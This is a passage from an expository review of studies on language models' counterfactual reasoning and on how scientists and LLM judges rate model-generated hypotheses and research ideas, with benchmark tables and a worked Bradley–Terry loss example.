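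TruthHypo also supplies the pair, so the model doesn't have to notice that two things might be connected. But it shows why a plausible hypothesis needs checking. Xiong and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no experiment. They split the model's reasoning into separate claims and calculate the share supported by earlier papers or the database. They report that this share helps identify true hypotheses. However, the check could penalise originality, because a correct idea that depends on an unrecorded fact would score badly.

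Researchers can check hypotheses more directly in machine learning, where they can quickly measure the effect of a change to a program. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), models proposed hypotheses about how changes to a neural network affect its accuracy, in some cases after seeing the results of 100 real experiments. Selecting among the hypotheses raised their accuracy above what a panel of models had expected.

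## Reasoning from premises that are false or not yet true

Suppose the city council learns that Mill Street lost 20 of its 30 parking spaces when the bus lane opened, and it wants to know how much the shops would have sold if the spaces had stayed. This is a counterfactual question because its premise is known to be false. The council can't rerun the past to answer it, as a researcher can rerun an experiment on a neural network. A question about a lane the council hasn't built yet calls for much the same reasoning, except that its premise could still come true.

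To answer, the council has to accept the premise even though it knows it is false, change everything that depends on it, and leave the rest alone. If Mill Street had kept its parking, it might have had more shoppers and heavier traffic, but the weather would have been the same. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give a simpler example, asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. If the premise were instead that New York is in Canada, the tower would still be in France.

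### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard method for such questions. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) apply it to the equation y = βx + u. For Mill Street, y could be the weekly takings, x the number of parking spaces, β the takings each space adds, and u everything else that affects trade. Suppose each space adds £500 a week, and the street now takes £20,000 a week with 10 spaces.

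1. **Infer the background.** u = 20,000 − 500 × 10 = 15,000.
2. **Change the premise.** Set x to 30 and keep u at 15,000.
3. **Compute the consequence.** y = 500 × 30 + 15,000 = 30,000.

The shops would have taken £30,000 a week. A forecast for a typical street with 30 spaces could be quite different, because u would be different. Miller and colleagues call the first step abduction, which is Peirce's word for forming hypotheses. Both work backwards from an observation.

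Miller and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, from scratch to do this. Each prompt listed pairs of x and y that followed one rule, pointed to one of the pairs, and gave a new x. The network had to estimate β from the examples, recover u for that pair and predict the new y. With enough examples in the prompt, its predictions were close to the best possible. Deeper networks and more varied training data gave better results. A transformer without attention, the component that can copy information from earlier in the prompt, did not improve with more examples. Three older kinds of network without attention learned the task, but less accurately than the full transformer.

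Transformers can therefore learn to make counterfactual predictions from examples in a prompt, at least in this simple form. But the data were invented numbers, every problem had the same causal structure, and the networks had learned no facts about the world that a premise could contradict.

### When stored knowledge gets in the way

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. They gave the models a premise to assume and varied how it related to common knowledge.

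| Premise | Question | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| New: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contrary to fact: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cactuses grow? | About 50% |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

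The models did worst when the premise contradicted what they had learned. Some of the expected answers are debatable, though. For example, someone could accept that rain spreads deserts and still doubt that it helps cactuses, because the rain would fall on them too.

Formal logic avoids that ambiguity, because an argument can be valid even if it concludes, falsely, that all cats are Siamese. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on six sets of reasoning problems. Accuracy averaged 72% when the content agreed with known facts and 58% when it conflicted with them. The gap halved to 7 points when models were asked first whether a statement was true in reality and then whether it followed from the premises. The models could evidently follow more of the logic than their first answers showed.

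Newer models still have a version of this problem. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on excerpts from Wikipedia and on copies in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on those details, every model scored lower with the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate overall, scored 7.8 points lower.

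Reciting the real answer accounted for only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' errors on these questions. Tighidet and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, but they found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to half of the details, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A mix of real and invented facts therefore seems harder for models than a wholly invented world. Most counterfactuals are such mixes, since they change one fact and keep the others.

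A model's expectations can interfere with its reasoning even when the premise is true. The independent researcher Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four models about the effects of 40 real policies. In one case, a daycare centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on policies with unsurprising effects, but by only 13.8 points when the effects were surprising. GPT-5.2 still got 94.5% of the surprising cases right when it had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no change. However, the studies of these policies were all prominent and published by 2020, so the models had probably encountered them in training.

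### Whether training helps

Yamin and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 160 counterfactual examples. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise was new, but barely improved when the premise contradicted known facts. In small networks that had learned only invented facts, the same kind of training taught the shortcut of repeating whatever name appeared in the premise. A model using this shortcut to say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in would be right if the premise put Paris in Italy, but wrong if it put New York in Canada. Including counterfactual examples from the start of training worked much better, raising accuracy to near 100% on even the hardest type of question. The researchers did not try this on a full-sized language model, and they warn that it can harm performance on factual questions.

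*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes a premise and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, it might say that 6 is divisible by 2, that it would not be if 6 were prime, and that it is once that supposition is dropped. The first and third answers should match. If they don't, the user can discard the response and try again until they do, which took about four attempts on average. A developer can also reward matching answers in post-training.

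Both uses improved results on school maths problems that the researchers had altered, for example by adding a condition that changed the answer, but brought little or no gain on the original problems. On altered programming problems, Llama models improved and the others got worse. All six models were small, with Microsoft's Phi-4 among the largest.

The check can also miss an error in the middle answer, which is the counterfactual one, because a model could still pass by returning to the original question. The first answer is also in the model's input when it writes the third, so training can teach it to copy that answer. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model for too long.

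### WhatIfBench: questions with no single answer

Most of these tests use questions with short, definite answers, and recent models do well on many of them. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six models on WhatIfBench, a benchmark of longer problems, and on two older benchmarks. On the older benchmarks, the models scored 90% to 93% on short factual questions with a false premise and 77% to 86% on formal counterfactual problems.

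In WhatIfBench, models must explain how a changed world would unfold. The researchers collected 611 questions from sites such as *xkcd What If*, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, AlternateHistory and Quora. They rewrote the questions to make each premise explicit and kept 220, of which 113 are on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 on both. Each question has its own marking criteria but no required outcome. For example, an answer about a world where smartphones never caught on could focus on slower mobile internet or on other portable devices.

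GPT-5.4 gives each answer two scores:

- **Causal structure.** GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and maps which claim leads to which. It then checks whether the answer explicitly supports each causal link. If an answer has 20 links and supports 13, it scores 65%.
- **Coverage.** GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms, following the later consequences and admitting uncertainty. The score is the average mark as a percentage of 10.

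The overall score is the average of the two.

| Model | Causal structure | Coverage | Overall | Causal structure, science | Causal structure, society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 68.4 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 64.9 | 49.4 |
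| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 49.6 |

The ranking is fairly solid. It stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 did the marking, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its overall score by less than a point. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the researchers did not score any answers written by people, so a historian might get 90 or 60. The causal score also doesn't measure truth. An answer can get full marks for clearly explaining a false mechanism, and a correct explanation can lose marks if it leaves an obvious step unstated.

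Every model had a higher causal score on science than on society, by 8 to 16 points, while coverage differed by only 2 to 5 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that physical laws constrain scientific scenarios more tightly than anything constrains social ones. But GPT-5.5's advantage on science disappeared when they gave it either of two prompts designed for counterfactual reasoning. It scored 64.0 on science and 68.3 on society with one prompt, and 69.2 and 69.6 with the other. For GPT-5.5, at least, the gap may have come partly from how explicitly it wrote out its reasoning about society.

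### How the answers break down

The researchers also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60 overall. The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, where an answer names a consequence without the steps that lead to it. Causal gaps appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Many answers also drifted from the premise. An answer about the world without smartphones would do this if it described people hailing taxis with an app. Drift occurred in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the others'.

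In one published example, a language model was asked what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. Its answer predicts a modest military benefit and a larger social effect. It notes that women already ferried and tested military aircraft, and argues that women with combat records would have made it harder to exclude women from the forces after 1945.

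The answer is sensible, but it got only 5 out of 10 for coverage. Its lowest mark was a 3, for not identifying an earlier change that would have made the policy possible in a country whose army, politicians and public largely opposed it. It also didn't explain how the forces would have recruited the women or whether they would have flown in separate squadrons, and it never mentioned the Soviet women who did fly in combat. These omissions would matter to a historian, but the prompt only told the model to answer "carefully and directly", and a reader who wanted a direct answer might not have minded.

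### Alternative history, scenarios and foresight

Serious alternative history takes much more than a page. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes accounts of a Confederate victory in the American Civil War that explain the diplomatic, political and economic forces of the following decades, much as academic history does. Organisations also write scenarios for practical use, to prepare for events that might happen. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell described several possible futures, including one in which oil producers restricted supply. Shell's leaders had therefore already thought through such a restriction when the 1973 embargo began.

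According to Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) in *Polyscene*, planners want each scenario to be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what people expect, and they want the scenarios in a set to differ in more than detail. A story in which the oil cartel splits up but its joint embargo continues would be inconsistent. They note that scenarios written by language models read smoothly but often become inconsistent. Their system avoids this by using explicit rules, which people have to write, to search for possible sequences of events.

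There is little evidence on how well current models do this kind of work. Studies from 2026 in which historians or planners rate a model's alternative histories or scenarios are hard to find. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) covers only models several generations old. Two other studies from 2026 test related skills, and their results support different conclusions.

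The first, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), had experts rate long answers to business problems. Forty-seven specialists wrote 413 questions based on cases from their careers, each with a checklist of what a good answer should include. Two experts marked every answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 56.9% of questions, GPT-5.5 on 51.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 34.1%. Human experts' answers passed on 92.4% of a subset of 33 questions.

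That gap is probably too wide. The human experts answered questions whose checklists they had written themselves. The question writers also had to keep revising, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist, so the test leaves out problems that are easy for models. And the questions require a decision in a realistic situation, with no false premise to maintain.

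The second study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), found that the best models predicted fundraising success better than people did. Models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could have looked up the result. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. But the models only had to choose between two projects at a time, which they could do by recognising what successful projects tend to look like, without working out how either project would unfold.

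## How scientists and automated judges rate model-generated hypotheses

A scientific hypothesis may take years to test, whereas a forecast about a Kickstarter campaign can be checked against the total raised when the campaign ends. Researchers therefore usually ask experts, or another model in their place, to judge how good a model's hypotheses are.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate hypotheses that models had proposed for the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The version of 3 December 2026 has a new title, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.

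### From a paper to five rated hypotheses

The researchers collected 121,640 papers posted after 2023 on preprint servers, where scientists share work before peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv, partly because most of its papers are in computing and mathematics, where few authors test hypotheses in the usual sense, and partly because models' training data usually includes it. They then took each paper through five steps:

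1. The model o3-mini read the paper and listed the hypotheses at the centre of its argument.
2. It wrote a short background and a puzzle, based on the paper's introduction and its review of earlier work, with instructions to leave out the authors' answer.
3. A program compared every sentence of the background and puzzle with the authors' hypotheses, using embeddings. If any sentence had a similarity above 0.82, the researchers discarded the text.
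4. Each of 26 models read the background and puzzle and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.
5. An author of the paper received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. At least two came from reasoning models and at least two from other models.

To set the threshold in the third step, the researchers had GPT-4.1 reword 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses 20 times each. A threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rewordings. Two annotators also read 300 of the backgrounds. One judged that 92% gave no hint of the direction of the authors' hypotheses, and the other put the figure at 82%. In most of the doubtful cases, the puzzle was how to achieve something, such as clearing the tumour cells that remain after chemotherapy. Such a puzzle implies that some approach will work, which leaves little room to predict failure.

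The researchers report that 98.6% of authors were satisfied with the extracted hypotheses. They counted authors who chose "OK with some deviations" as satisfied, and only those who chose "hallucinations" as dissatisfied.

The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, and 5,259 of them returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in field, career length, citations and earlier work involving AI, but they may have differed in how they felt about AI, which the researchers could not observe. Everyone had to pass a short test on what the ratings meant before giving any.

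| Rating | What the scientist judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How much the hypothesis adds to the background supplied | 1–9 |
| Feasibility | Whether an experiment could test it | 1–9 |
| Probability | How likely it is to be true, before anyone tests it | 1–9 |
| Willingness to pursue | How likely the scientist would be to study it for a new paper | 1–7 |

### Predictions that nothing will happen

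The December title refers to null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues count a null hypothesis only if the researcher expects it to be true. They exclude the formal statements of "no difference" between two groups that many papers include only so that a statistical test can reject them.

One published example concerns how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because the hostility comes from stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that seeing more opposing views would make people warmer towards the other side. The hypothesis from o3, a reasoning model, was that it would soften the feelings of weak partisans and harden those of strong ones. Both models' hypotheses are sensible, but neither allows for feeds having no effect.

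Authors proposed at least one null (a prediction of no effect) in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, no model proposed a null of any kind. The models did identify some of the puzzles that invite a null. Where at least one model proposed one, the authors had done so about 4% of the time, five times their usual rate.

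Both researchers and models rarely proposed null hypotheses. In a sample of 10,000 papers, researchers had proposed them in 103, while Llama 3.1 8B proposed them for 33, GPT-4.1 for 6, and o3 for 2. Bao and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help a model think of null hypotheses, but these counts don't support this, as OpenAI's reasoning models were among the least likely to propose one.

With numbers this small, a few errors by the program that detects nulls could matter. It made about 5 mistakes per 1,000 test examples, which is close to the rate it was used to measure. But it found nulls in only 1 or 2 of every 10,000 answers from some models, so it can't often mistake an ordinary hypothesis for a null.

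The comparison between authors and models is a bigger problem, because the authors' hypotheses came from finished papers, and a team that found no effect may write as if it had expected none. Bao and colleagues accept that the authors also had experience and early results that no background text could give a model. The instructions may also have made models less likely to predict null results, because they asked for "publishable" hypotheses and journals are known to prefer positive findings.

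The gap did persist in other checks. Giving the models a paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference. On 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, the human rate was 1.0%, and no model's rate exceeded 0.35%.

Bao and colleagues think the main cause is the training data. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so models rarely read about effects that turned out not to exist. Post-training might also contribute, but the evidence is inconsistent. After post-training, two small models proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses, while a third proposed 3% more.

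It would matter if models tended not to propose null hypotheses, even though people seldom propose them either. The city council's best explanation for its shop takings included the claim that the bus lane makes no difference. A model that proposes only effects might list ten ways bus lanes harm trade and omit the possibility that they don't.

The December version also analyses abstracts from 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and rose more in medicine. Polishing old abstracts with Claude Opus 5.5 didn't change how many null statements they contained, so AI editing alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Researchers may instead have moved towards large datasets, in which non-significant results are rarer. The analysis does not identify which papers used AI, so it cannot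 show that AI caused the change. The paper also includes a simulation of how AI could speed up research while biasing what a field believes, but its settings are only illustrative.

### Whether the hypotheses were varied

Bao and colleagues used embeddings to compare the hypotheses. When different non-reasoning models worked on the same paper, their hypotheses were more alike than those of any other group. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in essays.

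The researchers also measured how varied each model's hypotheses were. They subtracted the embedding of the background from that of the hypothesis to get the direction and distance between them. Across many papers, these directions varied more for reasoning models than for other models, and the reasoning models' spread did not differ significantly from the authors'.

That result favours reasoning models, but it covers only variety across papers. Each model answered once per paper, so the result doesn't show whether a model would give the same idea to everyone who asked about the same paper. Embedding distances are also only a rough guide to differences in meaning.

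### What scientists would pursue

The researchers compared each scientist's ratings of different hypotheses, which removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for a hypothesis's probability of being true was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

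Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these more feasible and probable but less novel. The most-cited scientists were slightly less willing than the least-cited to pursue a model's hypothesis, although they didn't rate the hypotheses significantly lower for quality. This reluctance was strongest among senior social scientists.

Bao and colleagues raise the possibility that a field could narrow even when models suggest a wide range of ideas, if scientists mostly pick the safe and familiar ones. However, they measured only what people said they would study. A scientist may also turn down a good idea for lack of money or equipment.

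Hypotheses in the social sciences received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. The researchers favour the explanation that social scientists work with competing theories, so a hypothesis that makes sense under one theory may look wrong to someone who holds another. They also checked whether the training data might contain too little social science, but in a sample of a public training collection, phrases from the social science backgrounds were more common than phrases from biology or chemistry. Social scientists may also be stricter. Each field rated only its own hypotheses, and the researchers have not established that biologists and sociologists mean the same thing by a 5.

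### A narrower claim than in June

The June title claimed that AI lacks the imagination "to diverge or negate". The December title drops the claim about divergence, and that version reports that reasoning models are about as diverse as human authors. The claim about nulls remains, with a clearer definition and more checks. The December version also softens some of the language, describing systems that draw only on published work as "largely limited" to recombination rather than "condemned to recombination".

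Even the narrower claim covers only older models. The 26 tested include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1, but none released in 2026 or made by Anthropic. Each model had one attempt and could not discuss or revise its hypotheses. The strongest models of December 2026 might propose more null hypotheses, but they might not, since the training data has the same gap.

The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, and they knew where these came from. They had also read a warning in the survey that some might be intentionally weak. The ratings can therefore show how scientists chose among a model's suggestions, but not whether they would have preferred a colleague's.

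### Models as judges of the same hypotheses

Few research teams can recruit 5,000 scientists, so many use LLM judges instead. Bao and colleagues gave three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and a research agent built on o4-mini) the same definitions and scales as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The judges mostly gave scores in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes barely widened the spread.

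In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, rated both the authors' hypotheses and the models'. They found the two groups about equally feasible and probable, but rated the models' hypotheses as more novel. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.3 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' 6.2. Gemini gave the models' 6.7 and the authors' 4.4.

The models' hypotheses might really be more novel, since their instructions asked for untested ideas. The design also puts the authors at a disadvantage because the background comes from the author's own introduction, which usually leads up to the author's hypothesis and may make it look like a small step. No scientist rated both groups in this study, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the judges' error.

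### Training a judge on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues also trained their own judge, a reward model based on the fairly small open model Qwen3-14B. They turned each scientist's ratings into comparisons, such as "this scientist found hypothesis A more novel than hypothesis B". The reward model scores every hypothesis on each quality, and training adjusts it so that the preferred hypothesis in each comparison scores higher.

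The method is a version of the Bradley–Terry model. If a hypothesis's strength is e raised to the power of its score, the chance that A beats B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The researchers also wanted the model to learn how strong each preference was. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(Δ − λm),

where Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters.

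Suppose the lead Δ is 1 and λ is 0.1. If the scientist rated the hypotheses 6 and 5, the rating gap m is 1 and the loss is −ln σ(0.9), or about 0.34. If the ratings were 8 and 3, m is 5 and the loss rises to −ln σ(0.5), or about 0.47. The larger loss pushes the model to score the two hypotheses further apart.

The researchers tested the result on pairs kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher. Guessing would score 50%.

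| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each hypothesis separately | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| o4-mini research agent, scoring separately | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini research agent, comparing the two directly | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Skywork, a leading general reward model | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |

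Gemini often gave both hypotheses in a pair the same score. These ties always counted as wrong, because the test included only pairs in which the scientists preferred one hypothesis. Its 30% accuracy therefore does not mean that it tended to prefer the hypotheses the scientists liked less.

Bao and colleagues report that their models beat the strongest alternatives by up to 27%, but those alternatives score each hypothesis separately. When the research agent compares hypotheses directly, it comes within 3 to 8 percentage points of the biology model, though its answers changed when the researchers swapped the order or reworded the question. The trained models also see the scientist's own hypotheses. Since scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, some of the gain may come from detecting that similarity.

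For a human benchmark, the researchers used reviews of 26,731 conference papers, where one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61% of the time. The trained models score higher, but on an easier task. They predict how one scientist rated two short hypotheses on a single quality, while the reviewers gave whole papers an overall score. A model trained this way also learns what scientists currently believe, so even a perfect copy of their judgement would rate a hypothesis as improbable when they wrongly consider it so.

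### Small changes in the question

The models Bao and colleagues used as judges were at least a year old by December, but newer ones have a similar problem with wording. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Ai2, tested six models released between 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

To find ideas that were almost certainly novel, the researchers went through reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth for its area. Papers counted as less novel if they met the opposite conditions. The researchers added ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written when given only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the best papers.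 A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources preferred the human idea every time. The best judge had got most of those pairs wrong.

In one test, each judge decided whether a single idea was novel. The standard instructions defined novelty and warned against crediting trivial changes. The researchers then removed either the warning or the whole definition. The table shows scores out of 100 for human ideas, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to novel and non-novel ideas.

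| Judge | Standard instructions | No warning | No definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 |

Removing the warning made GPT-5.4 a much better judge and Claude Opus 4.6 a worse one. A developer who tuned the instructions on one judge could therefore get worse results after switching to another. Giving the judges related papers improved some by about 6 points and made little difference to the rest.

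The changes could be far larger when judges had to choose between two ideas. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without revealing which, could reverse its choice on more than half of the pairs and change its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. These reversals show that the judge is inconsistent whether or not the researchers' labels are correct, because two opposite answers about the same pair can't both be right. The test also used ideas from the two extremes, and ordinary ideas, which fall between them, should be harder to tell apart.

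### When experts and judges disagree

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, study an earlier stage of research, the choice of a question. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. The researchers gave models the prior work each paper had built on and asked for five questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then compared these with the paper's actual research question.

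The comparison favours the models, because only the best of their five questions counted. When the judges scored each question separately, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions together, the share rose to 49%, mainly because they gave fewer ties.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing which question came from GPT-5.5.

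| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Prose style probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because a model also wrote the authors' questions, reconstructing them from the papers. The experts thought that many of GPT-5.5's questions copied the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed too close to the papers supplied. The study was small, with two experts and 50 pairs, and the experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Still, both experts preferred the authors' questions overall, while both automated judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

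Embedding similarity failed to detect the narrowness, and rated the authors' questions as closer to the background papers than the models' questions were. A question about a small flaw in one experiment can use words that the original paper never used, while a broad question about the same subject may repeat its main terms. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini directly how tied each question was to its sources, it rated GPT-5.5's questions as narrower than the authors'. Its earlier novelty ratings had not taken enough account of this narrowness.

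### Marks in the middle

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found a similar gap between a judge's reasons and its scores. They used RINoBench, a set of 1,381 machine learning ideas with experts' novelty scores from 1 to 5 and written reasons for them. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned 61% to 80% of the points in the experts' reasons. But they mostly gave scores in the middle of the scale, and five of the six never correctly gave a 1 or a 5. HypoArena's judge also gave scores in a narrow range, but near the top of its scale.

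To get better ratings, the researchers had a model reason about an idea and recorded its internal activity just before it began its answer. A simple statistical program, trained on the experts' novelty scores, then predicted the score from that activity. This worked 22% better on average than the best alternative for each model, and most models became able to identify some ideas at both extremes. This suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about novelty that is missing from its stated score. There may not be much of it, because the best result was only 25 out of 100 on the researchers' main measure.

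Automated judges of student essays also tend to give middling marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports a test of three systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays from three universities. The systems gave the same broad grade as the human examiners between 35% and 65% of the time. How bad that is depends on how often two human examiners would agree about the same essays. The systems undermarked the best essays and overmarked the weakest, and they gave too much credit for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Such a marker could fail to recognise essays with original ideas.

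In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by five models. Human readers gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An LLM judge that was not told who had written the stories gave the human ones 4.90 and every one of the models' stories a 5. Among the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no relationship with the readers' (a correlation of 0.01).

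Measures that use a formula instead of a judge did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how little a text derives from existing writing, had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity. Readers tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories whose sentences differed more in meaning, perhaps because those stories were less coherent.

### Copied ideas that look new

Human raters may also mistake a copied idea for an original one if they have not read its source, especially if a model has reworded it. Sternlicht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Pruthi in which experts were told to look for the sources of research documents written by models, and found ideas copied from earlier papers.

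The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study rated novelty against the short background in front of them, and the survey did not ask them to search for earlier work. A hypothesis could therefore get a 9 for novelty even if another laboratory had published it years before. Scientists who wrote a paper know its subject well and would recognise many such cases, but a model can also borrow from a field they don't read. Finding the source then takes a deliberate search, and if that search fails, the idea may still be somewhere the searcher did not look.

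## What happens to research ideas when people carry them out

Rating a research idea means guessing how it would turn out, so carrying it out is a better test. In the largest study to test a model's ideas this way, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford University had experts judge ideas on paper, then recruited experts to turn some of them into finished projects. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, so the results are not a guide to current models.

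### More novel on paper

More than 100 researchers in language processing took part in the first study, published in 2024. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea, and 79 reviewed ideas. The ideas covered seven topics, including social bias, factual accuracy and programming. Each idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model that a researcher could try within three months. The reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the model, rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas.

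The model had an advantage because the study compared a shortlist of its ideas with a single idea from each person. The model drafted about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and the researchers' system ranked them and kept the best. Most of the human writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their previous ideas.

### A hundred hours per idea

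In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. After naming their preferred topics, 24 researchers were randomly assigned a model's idea and 19 a person's, without being told the source. They spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

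| Average score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, on paper | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once people carried them out, the model's ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas on any measure. The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed nearly the same, and only their overall score fell.

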